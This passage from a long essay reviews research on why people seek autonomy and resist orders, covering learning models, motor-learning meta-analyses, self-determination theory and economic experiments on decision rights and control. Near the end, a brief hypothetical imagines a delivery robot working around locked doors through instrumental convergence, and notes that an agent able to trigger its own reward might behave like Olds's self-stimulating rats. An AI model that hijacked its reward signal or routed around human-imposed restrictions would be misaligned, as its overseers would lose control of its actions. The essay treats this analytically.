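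According to Brown University (2014), the researchers built the model to study credit assignment, the problem of working out which action deserves the credit for a result, rather than to explain why people like choosing. A good result after following an instruction is evidence only that the instruction was good, so it makes sense for people to learn about their own judgment mainly from their own decisions. On this view, selection favoured accurate learning, and the preference for free choice is a by-product. Niv and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that people pay more attention when they have to decide for themselves.

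Valérian Chambon and colleagues reported a related result in 2020 from four experiments in which about 100 participants gained or lost money after free or imposed choices. According to ENS's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), participants gave more weight to good news than to bad after free choices, but weighed both equally after imposed ones. The science journalist Michele Solis reports that they also learned more slowly from imposed choices. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* likewise found higher learning rates after free choices than after instructions.

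In simulations by Chambon and colleagues, agents with this bias earned more than agents without it on the same tasks, so the researchers suggest that the bias may be adaptive. But those tasks may not resemble ancestral life. Someone who discounts bad news about a favourite berry patch will keep going back after it has stopped producing.

The strength of the bias is also uncertain. People often repeat a choice out of habit, and in a statistical model this can look like learning more from good news. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people and found that allowing for habit in the model reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, showed that even models that allow for habit can indicate a bias in simulated agents that have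 habits but no bias. The error disappeared after about 7,000 trials, but typical experiments have 200 to 400.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues devised a stricter test and applied it to ten experiments, including Chambon's four. The bias was reliable in five of the ten on one measure and in four on another. Only one of Chambon's four showed a reliable bias on both. Together, the ten experiments still showed a bias. But the test compared good news with bad news, not free choices with imposed ones, so it neither confirms nor refutes the difference between free and imposed choices, which is the finding that matters most here.

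### Choosing how to practise

If choosing improves learning in general, it should also help people learn physical skills. In a 1997 experiment, people practised throwing tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand. One group could ask for feedback on their technique whenever they wanted, and a yoked group got feedback at the same times without asking. The group that could ask threw more accurately in a later test. Dozens of similar experiments followed, and researchers recommended self-controlled practice for surgeons, musicians and physiotherapy patients.

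In *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) combined 52 results from such experiments, with 2,061 participants. People who controlled some part of their practice did better than yoked learners by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, but the average was 0.54 in published experiments and almost exactly zero in unpublished ones. Experiments that found a benefit seem to have been much more likely to reach a journal.

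After correcting for this, McKay and colleagues estimated the benefit at 0.11 standard deviations, and two other correction methods gave 0.05 and 0.04. The p-values of the published successes also followed the pattern expected if there were little or no real effect. Four experiments whose researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance found an average benefit of 0.02.

Choosing could still have an effect on practice. McKay and colleagues say their results are compatible with a benefit as large as 0.26. Detecting an effect of 0.11 would take about 2,600 participants, but the median experiment had 36. *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs* (McKay, Bacelar and colleagues, 2023), a later meta-analysis, again concluded that earlier research had greatly exaggerated the benefits.

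This criticism doesn't undermine the potter's advantage, because yoked learners get the same information as those who choose, and the calculation never implied that choosing helps in itself. But the results are evidence against the broader idea that people learn better simply because they feel in control. If that were true, even trivial choices, such as picking the colour of a golf ball, should help. Some early experiments found that they did, but McKay and colleagues found no reliable difference between kinds of choice and little good evidence that any of them helped. The antenna experiments suggest that choosing may matter more when people are testing ideas than when they are training a movement, but those experiments had far fewer participants.

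### Learning from other people

Even the first potter's method is slower than learning from a good teacher. A teacher who knows that the cut-off is 30 per cent can show a pupil one pot with 29.5 per cent sand that held and one with 30.5 per cent that cracked. The pupil then learns from two pots what would take seven by the first potter's method. She doesn't even have to trust the teacher, since she can make the same two pots herself.

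Herbert Simon argued in 1990 that docility is useful because nobody has the time or knowledge to check everything they learn from others. People who readily accept instruction therefore have a large advantage. Society can exploit this by also teaching them to do things that benefit others at their own expense. Suppose instruction gives a person skills worth 10 units of fitness, but following the parts that only help others reduces her fitness by 3. She is still 7 units better off than someone who refuses to learn from anyone.

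Simon's argument still allows for selective resistance. Someone who could recognise the harmful instructions and refuse only those would be 10 units better off instead of 7. Simon assumed that people usually cannot tell which instructions are harmful. The better they can, for example through epistemic vigilance, the more they should refuse.

Copying also has limits, as the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed with a model in 1988. To illustrate, suppose knowing the right way to find food is worth 10, working it out alone takes effort worth 4, and conditions change in one generation out of five. People who learn alone get 6. The first person to copy someone from the previous generation makes no effort and is right four times in five, so she gets 8 on average. As copying spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be several generations out of date. Once 62.5 per cent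 of people copy, copiers are right only 60 per cent of the time and get 6, the same as people who learn alone.

So a population should always contain some people who find things out for themselves, at least sometimes. But learning alone is then no better than copying, so it is a weak explanation for a strong drive for autonomy. People would do better to copy first and work things out alone only when the copied method fails. If everyone did this, they would get 9.2 on average, minus the effort of checking. Selection should therefore favour people who take advice and test it over people who resist it.

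Teaching can also discourage people from looking further. In 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children a toy that could do four things, one of which was squeak. An adult deliberately taught some of the children how to make it squeak. With others, she seemed to set off the squeaker by accident, stopped partway through the lesson, or demonstrated nothing. The children who had the full lesson concentrated on the squeaker and found fewer of the toy's other functions than the rest. This was reasonable, because a teacher who knows a toy and shows only one function implies that there are no others.

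Bonawitz's experiment shows that self-direction can be useful where teachers don't know everything. But the children who had the lesson took the adult's hint and explored less, rather than resisting. If people had evolved to protect their own learning from instruction, one might expect a lesson to make them more determined to explore.

### Skills that others value

The psychologist William von Hippel connects autonomy with learning over a lifetime. In *The Social Leap* (2018), he argued that human ancestors survived on the savannah by cooperating. In *The Social Paradox* (2025), he adds that people in cooperative groups also needed something to offer. He argues in *How the Twin Desires of Connection and Autonomy Motivate Us to Success* that groups at risk of starvation could not keep feeding members who consumed more than they contributed. In his view, people therefore evolved a need for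 autonomy, which leads them to look for what they do well and work at it.

Suppose a tenth hunter would add 1 unit of food to a band, while its first good maker of fishing nets would add 5. A boy who is bad with a spear but good with string should make nets, even if his father wants him to hunt. Von Hippel thinks people are usually the best judges of which work suits them because they know what they enjoy and how much practice they can stand. Others may give bad guidance even when they mean well, so the need for autonomy makes people resist it.

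Unlike the potter's calculation, this explains why people would want to choose for themselves. Much of the relevant information is private. The clever net-maker knows how bored he gets on a hunt, while his father can only guess. The idea could also explain why young people, who have the most time to benefit from a skill, want to choose their own path.

Von Hippel supports his account mainly with examples, and some suggest that other people know a lot about a person's talents. He began to think he was clever in first grade, after another boy called him the smartest in the class. When his son realised that he was bad at rugby, von Hippel suggested golf. Children can benefit from such advice, although von Hippel would reply that autonomy does not mean ignoring it.

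Von Hippel's picture of the past also conflicts somewhat with the anthropology. In *For a happier life, we must balance two old psychological needs*, he compares autonomy to fat, salt and sugar, which people crave because they used to be scarce. His ancestral foragers nearly always had to go along with the group. The foragers Woodburn described could move to another camp, and some parents in egalitarian bands let their children refuse tasks. Both descriptions may be partly right, since people can be free to refuse an order and still be afraid to walk off alone. But autonomy cannot have been as scarce as sugar if most adults could ignore anyone who gave them orders.

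### Curiosity and anger

These accounts explain why people want to explore better than they explain why people get angry when told what to do. Following an order can teach someone more than choosing freely, as when they are told to try an unfamiliar fruit and would otherwise have picked the usual one. If autonomy-seeking were only a desire to learn, people should welcome orders to do new things and be bored by orders to repeat old ones. A desire to learn also doesn't explain why a teenager refuses to wash the dishes, since they learn no more by sitting down instead.

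The students at Duke did not learn anything by changing their opinions either. Like the empowerment account, the learning account has trouble explaining why a neighbour who blocks a path is more annoying than a fallen tree.

People can learn something by refusing an order, as when a child misbehaves to find out what makes a parent angry. This would explain some of the limit-testing that parents complain about. But a child who only wanted to know what would happen could refuse calmly. She would also stop once she knew, whereas reactance can persist long after everyone knows how the argument will go.

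Von Hippel's account comes closest to explaining resistance, because it gives people a reason to distrust even well-meant direction. But it should apply mainly to decisions that shape a life, such as what trade to learn or whom to marry, and people can resent even a request to pass the salt if the tone is wrong. Perhaps the mechanism is crude and responds to every order as if it were an attempt to run one's life. In that case some cue must trigger it, and if the cue is pressure from another person, the account becomes hard to distinguish from one based on defence against exploitation.

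The learning account makes one prediction of its own, which is that people's reactions to detailed orders depend on their skill. An apprentice who is told exactly how much sand to use loses the chance to experiment that she would have if she were told only to make a pot that won't crack. Beginners should welcome detailed instructions because they don't yet know what to try. As their skill grows, they should come to resent being told how to do the work more than being told what to make. If beginners resented detailed instructions just as much as skilled workers do, their anger would probably have little to do with learning.

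## Self-regulation, and the view that there is no separate drive

Deci and Ryan argue that autonomy is useful because it lets people take all their needs into account. They describe it as a general capacity to rank one's needs and act on them as a whole, so that no single reward or pressure takes over. A potter's apprentice who follows detailed orders all day may learn little about clay, and she may also miss lunch. Whoever gives the orders cannot feel her hunger or her sore back. Deci and Ryan see autonomy as the human version of something all living things do, since even a simple organism has to keep its parts working together.

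A simple example shows why such a capacity would be useful. Suppose an animal has enough food and water in its body to last ten hours. Each hour it can visit either a feeding place, which adds three hours' worth of food, or a pool, which adds three hours' worth of water. If it always chooses the food because it tastes better, it dies of thirst after ten hours with thirty hours' worth of food in its body. If it chooses whichever is running lower, it makes a net gain of one hour's worth of both every two hours.

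### Olds's rats

Deci and Ryan's example is a series of experiments by James Olds, who put electrodes into rats' brains in the 1950s. His review *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958) explains that the current could reward or punish a rat, depending on where in the brain it went. Rats would press a lever to get the rewarding kind, and one averaged more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours. In another test Olds describes, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food entered a T-shaped maze with food in both arms. It received the current halfway down the right arm and always stopped there, never going on to the food. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) found that rats would even starve because they worked for the current instead of eating.

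Deci and Ryan think autonomy keeps people off such "maladaptive, even disastrous, paths". The rats show how dangerous it is when one reward captures behaviour. They are weaker evidence that autonomy prevents this, because rats are living things too and their self-regulation failed. Electrodes may be an unfair test, since the rats' ancestors never encountered them, but drugs can also make people neglect food and sleep.

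The rats wanted the current and were not resisting anyone, so a tendency to get angry at other people's orders would not have helped them. If reactance existed to protect self-regulation, people should resent a cake they can't resist about as much as a threat, but they generally don't.

### One capacity or many mechanisms

Evolutionary psychologists such as David Buss, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby expect the mind to consist largely of specialised mechanisms, because our ancestors faced specific problems. A mechanism for avoiding snakes, for example, would not help someone learn grammar. Deci and Ryan quote Buss's view that psychological mechanisms "are likely to be domain-specific". On this view, a general capacity for self-regulation seems doubtful, since it is not obvious which problem it solved.

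Deci and Ryan agree that people have many specialised mechanisms, but argue that a mind made only of these would be a "heap of stones". Something has to decide, for example, whether a hungry person who sees a snake among the berries should run or keep picking. Tooby and Cosmides had suggested that emotions coordinate these mechanisms, but Deci and Ryan reply that emotions need regulating themselves.

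The dispute has limited bearing on reactance, because both accounts involve an ability to detect coercion. Deci and Ryan give this ability as an example of a specific mechanism that serves the general need for autonomy, and the defence account also requires it. The two accounts differ over what it protects. Suppose an aunt insists, out of kindness, that her nephew eat a third helping. She gains nothing, so a defence against exploitation should respond only weakly. But she is overriding his sense of being full, so a defence of self-regulation should respond more strongly.

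A more basic problem is that balancing one's needs does not require disliking orders. If an employer tells a thirsty worker to stop for a drink, obeying helps the worker balance their needs. Self-regulation explains why people would weigh an order against their needs, but not why the order itself would annoy them.

Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) still hold that the capacity for autonomy has biological and evolutionary roots, but they say the psychological processes involved cannot simply be reduced to other levels of analysis. That position is reasonable for a theory of proximate causes, but it also means that their evidence about well-being, however good, leaves the evolutionary argument mostly untested.

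### Reactive and reflective autonomy

Deci and Ryan can reply that annoyance at orders is not what they mean by autonomy. Koestner and Losier (1996), in *Distinguishing Reactive versus Reflective Autonomy*, gave the two separate names. Reflective autonomy is Deci and Ryan's kind, in which a person weighs outside influences against their own interests and values and then decides. The idea of reactive autonomy comes from the psychologist Henry Murray, who in 1938 described a need to resist coercion and defy authority. Murray thought that people with a strong need for this would avoid regular jobs and see marriage as bondage. Koestner and Losier expect such people to become reactant easily.

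Since self-determination theory does not count defiance as self-endorsed action, reactance should go with being controlled and have little to do with self-direction.

Koestner and Losier tested this in three studies. They measured reactive autonomy by asking people to circle adjectives that described them. Adjectives such as "headstrong" and "rebellious" raised the score, while "cooperative" and "tactful" lowered it. They measured reflective autonomy by asking people to rate how they would respond to imagined events, such as losing a promotion to a colleague. Looking for reasons in one's own performance counted as autonomous. Assuming the colleague had played politics counted towards a control orientation, which means organising one's behaviour around rewards and pressures.

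The two kinds of autonomy were almost unrelated among 141 people, with a correlation of .14, while reactive autonomy and the control orientation correlated at .31. The correlations were similar among the 115 people in the other two studies, at .10 and .34. People high in reactive autonomy were also much less agreeable.

In the second study, 51 female students reported on their moods twice a day for two weeks. Those high in reactive autonomy reported more bad events, and those high in reflective autonomy reported fewer. In the third, 60 students recorded every social interaction of at least ten minutes for a week. Students higher in reactive autonomy had less pleasant interactions with authority figures, but got on with their peers about as well as anyone else. Students higher in reflective autonomy had more pleasant interactions with peers. The result about authority figures rests on little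 data, since students averaged only two such interactions and 19 had none.

Koestner and Losier admit that the two kinds of autonomy may seem unrelated partly because they measured them so differently. Another problem is that the adjectives "hostile", "arrogant" and "tactless" all count towards reactive autonomy, so it is not surprising that high scorers are disagreeable.

Even if reactance and autonomy are unrelated as traits, reactance may still protect autonomy. Coughing protects the lungs, even though people who cough a lot don't usually have the healthiest lungs. Likewise, the people who rebel most may be those whose autonomy has been under the most pressure, which would fit the Flemish survey's link between frustration and reactance. Deci and Ryan similarly suggest that responses to thwarted needs had some adaptive value in bad conditions, but tend to persist where people no longer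 need them.

### Obstacles, anger and rank

There may be no separate drive for autonomy, and reactance may be a by-product of having goals. Anyone who wants something will oppose whatever is in the way, and if the obstacle is a person, anger may make that person give way. An order also implies that the person giving it has higher rank, and people care about rank for reasons other than autonomy. People also regard their time and their bodies as their own, so an order about how to use them can feel like theft. Together, these could produce most of what psychologists call reactance, even if selection never favoured a desire for autonomy itself.

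This view explains several awkward cases well. The neighbour's fence is more annoying than the fallen tree because anger may influence the neighbour. A blunt note is worse than a polite one because its writer claims more authority. The order to wash the dishes did not block the teenager's goal, but obeying would have meant accepting a lower rank and turning a favour into a duty. The Duke students are harder to explain because they shifted their opinions in private, where they had no rank to defend.

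The by-product view draws on so many ingredients, though, that it can explain almost any result after the fact. The ingredients may also have evolved for the functions that other accounts assign to reactance. If anger evolved because it made people stop exploiting each other, then anger at a bossy neighbour serves that function, and calling it a by-product is misleading.

### Reactance as an ordinary goal

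Schumpe and Leander argue that reactance is special in its content but not in the process behind it. They take their network of goals and means from goal-systems theory, in which each means has a limited total strength of connection to goals. Because of this limit, they think an action seems to serve one goal better when it harms another. The theory also implies that a means seems less useful when there is another way to reach the same goal.

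If reactance works like the pursuit of any other goal, people should accept substitutes. Schumpe and Leander cite an experiment in which people read a threatening message about skin cancer. Readers showed less reactance when the message offered two ways to protect themselves, sunscreen or clothing, than when it offered only one. The by-product view also predicts this, since a second option makes the obstacle smaller.

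Another set of experiments fits that view less well. Schumpe and colleagues let some participants give their opinion of a decoy object before they saw the product that the researchers wanted them to like. These participants showed less reactance to the product and liked it more than participants who had no chance to comment. Commenting on the decoy did not remove any obstacle connected with the product, so the result suggests that people have a general goal of asserting their freedom, which they can satisfy wherever they get the chance. But the participants may only have been venting frustration, and the researchers did not measure whether they felt they had regained any freedom.

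Some other evidence supports a general goal. *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* reports three studies in which people who felt short of autonomy wanted more of it, as hungry people want food. But people who had plenty of autonomy did not want it any less, unlike people who have eaten, and this does not fit well with the idea that a decoy satisfies the need.

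Autonomy-seeking and reactance could have an evolved function even if they rely on the same mental processes as desires that did not evolve, such as the desire to collect stamps. People also pursue food through ordinary goal-directed behaviour. They plan meals, eat rice when there is no bread, and find cake more tempting on a diet, but this does not make hunger a by-product.

### A motivation to control

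In *Folk Knowledge and Academic Learning*, Geary offers an evolutionary reason for opposing obstacles that does not involve a drive for autonomy. He proposes that people evolved a motivation to control the relationships, food, territory and other resources that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. He writes that psychologists agree that people want some control over such things but disagree about whether this desire evolved. He argues that any heritable tendency that helps people gain control of these resources will spread.

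The desire for control need not be conscious. But people can imagine what Geary calls a "perfect world", in which they have the control they want, and look for ways to make the real world more like it. When something blocks a goal, their attention shifts to themselves, the goal and the obstacle.

If Geary is right, people want to direct their own actions mainly because it helps them get other things. We would then expect them to give up that freedom readily when following someone else would get them more, as when a hunter follows a leader who knows where the animals are. People often do this, but they also resent orders when obeying would get them what they want, as with the order about the dishes.

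Geary's argument also does not establish a single motive for control, because hunger, fear and ambition could each make people seek control over something. He presents control as one way of organising many mental systems under a single principle, so it may be more a description of what they have in common than a separate drive.

### Restrictions that do no harm

The clearest way to tell a dedicated drive from a by-product is to impose a restriction that blocks none of the person's other goals. Suppose a participant can keep one of two sealed envelopes and knows that each contains £10. Either the participant or a stranger picks the envelope. If people object to restrictions only because restrictions block their goals, they should not care who picks, but if they have a drive to direct their own actions, they should prefer to pick and might even give up 10p to do so.

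The experiment would also have to exclude the other factors in the by-product view. The stranger should be anonymous and polite, so that neither rank nor anger affects the result. The participant should not have been expecting to choose, because losing the choice may then feel like losing a possession. There should also be no later rounds in which the stranger could do harm. If people still paid to pick, as in Munuera's experiment with the images, the by-product view would need another explanation.

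Habit is one possible explanation. Choosing is usually useful, so people may learn to like it for its own sake, as misers learn to love money. A learned liking should fade if people experience hundreds of harmless restrictions, whereas an evolved one might not. Deci and Ryan would add that it matters whether people accept the arrangement. Someone who thinks it is fair for the stranger to hand out the envelopes still acts autonomously when taking one.

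If people did not mind, that would not settle the matter either, because a dedicated drive might respond only to signs of pressure. Researchers could make the stranger bossier, but that would bring back rank and anger as possible causes. The conditions most likely to trigger a dedicated drive are therefore also those that the by-product view can readily explain, so a convincing test would have to add pressure a little at a time.

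### Goals without ancestors

These views have different implications for agents that have goals but no evolutionary history. If reactance is a by-product of having goals, a robot that delivers parcels in an office building should work around a locked door to the extent that the door delays its parcels, whether a person locked it or the lock jammed. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find some of the same intermediate aims useful. But the robot should ignore a locked door on a day without deliveries. It would have no anger, pride or sense of ownership unless its design or training supplied them.

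On the self-regulation view, the key factor is how many aims the robot has to balance. If it must also keep its battery charged and avoid bumping into people, it needs a way to rank these aims, and an order to keep delivering would be one more aim to rank. Its designers could choose whether that order overrides everything else. If the robot pursued only a single reward signal and could trigger it directly, it might behave like Olds's rats.

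Having goals would not be enough to give the robot a dedicated drive for autonomy, which would have to come from its design or training. A robot with that drive might object when someone told it which of two equally short corridors to take.

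## Experiments that separate the explanations

Experiments can test cases in which the accounts make different predictions. For example, if someone objects to being told which of two equally short corridors to take, a wish to keep useful options open would not explain the objection, because the person has lost nothing useful. Researchers can vary whether a person or chance imposes a restriction, whether anyone intended it, whether people can still avert it, and whether it harms them. The table shows how strongly each account predicts that people will resist.

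| Account | Person or chance | Intended or accidental | Avertable or final | Harmful or harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against exploitation | More against a person | More if intended, above all if the other person gains | More if refusing can still work | Some resistance even if harmless, because worse orders may follow |
| Keeping options open | No difference | No difference | More if the option can still be saved | None if the option was worthless |
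| Resisting domination | More against a person, especially an equal | More if intended | More if allies could still help | Some resistance even if harmless, because status is at stake |
| Faster learning | No difference | No difference | No clear prediction | None if there is nothing to learn |
| Self-regulation | No difference if the same need suffers | Little difference | No clear prediction | None if no need suffers |
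| By-product of having goals | More against a person, if anger can move them | More if it implies higher rank | More if effort can remove the obstacle | None, unless rank or ownership is involved |

### Freedom, power and interference

Economists have studied what people will pay for a decision right, the authority to make a particular decision. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, distinguish three reasons for wanting one. People may value freedom, meaning that their own preferences determine what happens to them, or power, meaning that their preferences determine what happens to someone else. Or they may dislike interference, meaning that someone else's preferences determine what happens to them.

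Neri and Rommeswinkel measure all three in bits, using mutual information, as empowerment does. In its simplest form, interference is:

$$I = \sum_{t}\sum_{o} p(o,t)\,\log_2\frac{p(o\mid t)}{p(o)}$$

Here t is what the other person prefers and o is what happens to the person affected. The formula measures how much knowing the preference helps predict the outcome. Suppose a stranger picks one of two cards for somebody and is equally likely to prefer either. Each card has an overall probability of one half, but the stranger always picks the one they prefer, so its probability given their preference is 1. Interference is therefore log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. If a coin flip decides instead, nobody's preference affects the outcome and interference is 0. The recipient has no influence in either case, so their empowerment is 0.

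In the experiment, 244 students in Cologne played a card game in pairs. One player in each pair bid for the right to pick a card. The bidder knew that a good card paid, for example, 75 points and a bad one 25, but not yet which card was good. A computer then drew a number from 1 to 100. If the bid was at least that number, the bidder paid the number drawn, found out which card was good and took it. Otherwise the partner picked a card from a different box, knowing which card was good for the partner but not which was good for the bidder.

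For the bidder, letting the partner pick was therefore a gamble with even odds. The right to pick guaranteed 75 points instead of an average of 50, so it was worth 25 points to a risk-neutral player and more to a risk-averse one. The researchers estimated how much more from each player's choices between lotteries and sure payments. By their estimate, players still bid an average of about 11 points more than the right was worth to them, around a fifth of the difference between a good card and a bad one.

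Neri and Rommeswinkel changed the game for some pairs to separate a liking for freedom from a dislike of interference. In this version, successful bidders automatically received a good card, so the right gave them nothing to choose and no power over the partner, but it still kept the partner from deciding. These bidders overbid about as much as those in the other versions. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 77 per cent of the 22 bidders analysed in this version. The other versions could not distinguish a dislike of interference from a liking for freedom, but one or the other best explained the behaviour of 56 per cent of 84 bidders. A liking for power best explained the behaviour of only about 5 per cent.

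Option value cannot explain the overbidding, because the 25 points already include the benefit of choosing later with better information. The defence and domination explanations fit the result better, since both predict that people will mind someone else deciding. But the partner did not know which card would hurt the bidder, and so could not have exploited them on purpose. If bidders still minded, their dislike was broader than a defence against exploitation needs to be.

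The estimate also depends on comparing an auction with a questionnaire about lotteries, and people may bid too much in auctions. Uncertainty about the partner's choice is a less likely explanation, because partners were easy to predict: more than 98 per cent of picks were the card that paid the picker best.

Interference mattered less in other experiments. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, found that most people would not pay to reduce interference when this brought them no practical benefit. The minority who would pay gave up a meaningful part of their earnings. In Cologne the decision right did have a practical benefit, which the researchers had to subtract to estimate the dislike of interference, so an error in the subtraction could be mistaken for that dislike.

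Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found that people who valued decision rights beyond their practical benefit tended to have a preference for self-determination. A preference for non-interference mattered only when people stood to lose something, which is roughly what one would expect of a defence against people who take things. Aversion to paternalism, in which others decide for a person's own good, was not a significant motive. This counts somewhat against the self-regulation view, on which well-meant pressure should provoke resistance too.

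### A stranger or a coin

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, came closer to the by-product test with two identical envelopes. They first gave each participant ten choices between two lotteries. In every choice, one lottery had a 25 per cent chance of paying 600 points and otherwise paid 1,600. The other had an equal chance of paying 600 points or a larger prize. The researchers varied the larger prize to estimate the amount at which the participant would like both lotteries equally.

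They then offered each participant this pair of equally attractive lotteries and measured how much the participant would give up to choose between them personally instead of letting another participant choose. The other participant received a fixed payment regardless of the result. The 1,422 participants would give up 67 points on average, about 5 per cent of what the lottery was worth. In a later version, the alternative was to let a coin decide, and the 195 participants would give up only 33 points to avoid that.

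The difference was larger among the people who had answered most consistently, for whom the researchers could be most confident that the two lotteries were equally attractive. These people would give up 76 points to avoid a person's pick and 15 to avoid a coin flip, which was not reliably different from zero.

So people minded losing the option to a stranger more than losing the same option to a coin. Neither option value nor learning predicts this. Defence against exploitation predicts that a person will matter, but this person had nothing to gain. Participants who said they trusted other people also paid about as much as those who did not, which is surprising if people choose in order to avoid being cheated. Supporters of the defence account can still argue that any human decision-maker triggers the response, but then they have to explain why the response depends so little on the risk of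 being exploited.

Freundt and colleagues point out that some participants may have paid to avoid randomness, since a stranger's pick is unpredictable too. That could explain why people paid anything to avoid the coin, but not why they paid more to avoid the stranger. The coin version also ran more than a year after the main experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Participants differed widely around these averages. About 54 per cent would pay to choose for themselves, 27 per cent would pay to have the stranger choose, and 19 per cent did not care. A drive as basic as hunger would be unlikely to be missing or reversed in nearly half of all people, so these results fit better with a mild preference that other concerns, such as fear of regret, can outweigh.

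Neri and Rommeswinkel describe an experiment by Butler and Miller that tested whether intention matters. People had to decide whether to trust another player with their payoff. They demanded better terms for trusting a player who could foresee the consequences and cared about them than for relying on a random device. When the player could not foresee the consequences, people demanded no more than they did with the random device, and in one version less. Defence against exploitation predicts this pattern, because someone who cannot foresee what an action will do cannot use it to exploit anyone.

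People also like to keep control when no other person is involved. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked 50 people to guess which of two shapes would win them £10 or, in other rounds, save them from losing £10. The results were random, so nobody could be right more than about half the time. Before each guess, participants saw a computer algorithm's success rate and fee, and could hand the decision to it.

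When handing over the decision was the better deal, participants still kept it 47 per cent of the time in rounds with gains and 48 per cent in rounds with losses. When it was the worse deal, they handed the decision over only about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers asked participants how accurate they thought they were, and overconfidence did not explain the result.

A dislike of human interference cannot explain this either, unless people treat algorithms like people. Learning cannot explain it, because participants did not find out whether their guesses in this part were right. Some may have disliked paying a fee. If that is not the reason, the simplest explanation is that people have a general liking for making their own choices and also dislike other people deciding for them.

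### Imposing a minimum

People may also retaliate when someone restricts them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a game between a principal and an agent. The agent starts with 120 units and the principal with none. The agent can give the principal any number of units, each worth twice as much to the principal as to the agent. The principal can impose a minimum before the agent gives anything, and the agent says in advance how much they would give with and without it.

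Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. The average gift fell by 12.9 units with a minimum of 5, by about 5.5 with a minimum of 10, and by 1.3 with a minimum of 20. The drop was smaller with higher minimums because they forced people who would have given little to give more.

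Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 people in total. They largely confirmed that many agents hold back when controlled, but usually not by enough to make control unprofitable. When they then ran a version with 228 people who earned a flat fee whatever they decided, control clearly did the principal more harm than good. Perhaps people are more generous with imaginary money and so have more generosity to withdraw. If so, studies that ask people to imagine a restriction may exaggerate how strongly they would resist a real one.

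Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, varied whether the minimum was imposed by the principal, as before, or by a third person who earned a flat fee and gained nothing from the agent's gift. The minimum was always 10 units, and 91 of the 235 participants were agents.

| Who decides on the minimum | Average gift with a minimum | Average gift without one | Agents who gave less with a minimum |
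|---|---|---|---|
| The principal (38 agents) | 17.5 | 21.2 | 42% |
| A neutral third person (53 agents) | 18.0 | 12.9 | 4% |

A minimum of 10 removes the same ten options, from 0 to 9, whoever imposes it. If agents resented losing options as such, they should have reacted similarly in both versions, but hardly any of them gave less when the third person imposed the minimum. Burdin and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that agents desire autonomy. They also doubt that agents were punishing principals for controlling them, because gifts under a minimum were nearly the same in both versions. The difference came from agents who gave more when the principal could have imposed a minimum but chose not to, which on this reading reflects gratitude for trust rather than resentment of control.

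The design may have hidden some resentment, though. When there was a minimum of 10 units, at least half the agents in each version gave exactly that amount and could not have given less. Agents who resented the third person also could not punish that person, since a smaller gift would have hurt only the principal, who had done nothing wrong.

If the difference between the two versions is real, it favours defence against exploitation over dislike of domination as the explanation. A defence against exploitation should produce more resistance to the principal, who gained from the minimum, than to the third person, who did not. A dislike of being dominated should have produced more than 4 per cent resistance to the third person, who was still acting like a boss by laying down rules, even without a stake in them.

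### Motives and reasons

*The Dynamic Reactance Interaction* reports an experiment that looks more directly at what the other person stands to gain. About 200 people played doctors or patients, and some faced a partner with a vested interest. Patients who had a depot (a slow-release medicine) forced on them by such a partner reported the most reactance and rated the depot as less attractive than before.

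The defence account predicts this, but ordinary suspicion could explain part of it. A patient who learns that a doctor has a personal interest in a medicine has good reason to think less of the medicine. Reactance should also have made the alternative, pills, more attractive, but the study found no reliable evidence that it did. The study also describes its comparison group as not threatened, so the groups may have differed in the pressure on the patient as well as in the doctor's motive.

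The usual questionnaires make it harder to separate suspicion from a loss of freedom. One common scale, which *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* used in a trial with 4,013 people, measures the threat to freedom with four statements, including that the message "threatened my freedom to choose" and that it "tried to manipulate me". Anyone who suspects manipulation therefore gets a higher score for threatened freedom, even if they feel free to ignore the message. People report a greater threat to freedom when they can see that someone intends to persuade them, but questions like these make it harder to tell whether they feel less free or are only suspicious.

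A good reason for a restriction may affect the speed of people's reactions more than their strength. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, measured the heart rates of 57 students in Salzburg while they imagined phoning a landlord about a flat. In one version, the landlord refused to rent to a student and hung up. In another, he apologised and said he had had bad experiences with student tenants. In a third, the student got the flat.

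The explanation hardly changed what students reported. On a five-point scale, they rated their reactance at 3.84 without an explanation and 3.78 with one, compared with 2.19 when they got the flat. Anger was also about the same after both refusals. But the unexplained refusal raised students' heart rates while they were reading about it, whereas the explained one raised them only later, when they were answering questions. The researchers suggest that people react at once to an unjustified restriction but need time to find arguments against a justified one.

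The similar ratings fit the option account, because the flat is gone either way. The faster reaction to the unexplained refusal fits an alarm that responds to hostile treatment. But hanging up is rude as well as unjustified, and rudeness alone could raise heart rate. The study had only about 19 students in each group and used an imaginary landlord, so it is modest evidence for either account.

### Restrictions that people can still avert

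People often talk themselves into liking a restriction instead of resisting it, which psychologists call rationalisation. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and resist it when they might still escape it. The researchers told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some students also read that the government had definitely decided to lower the limits, and others that the change would probably happen but still needed a vote.

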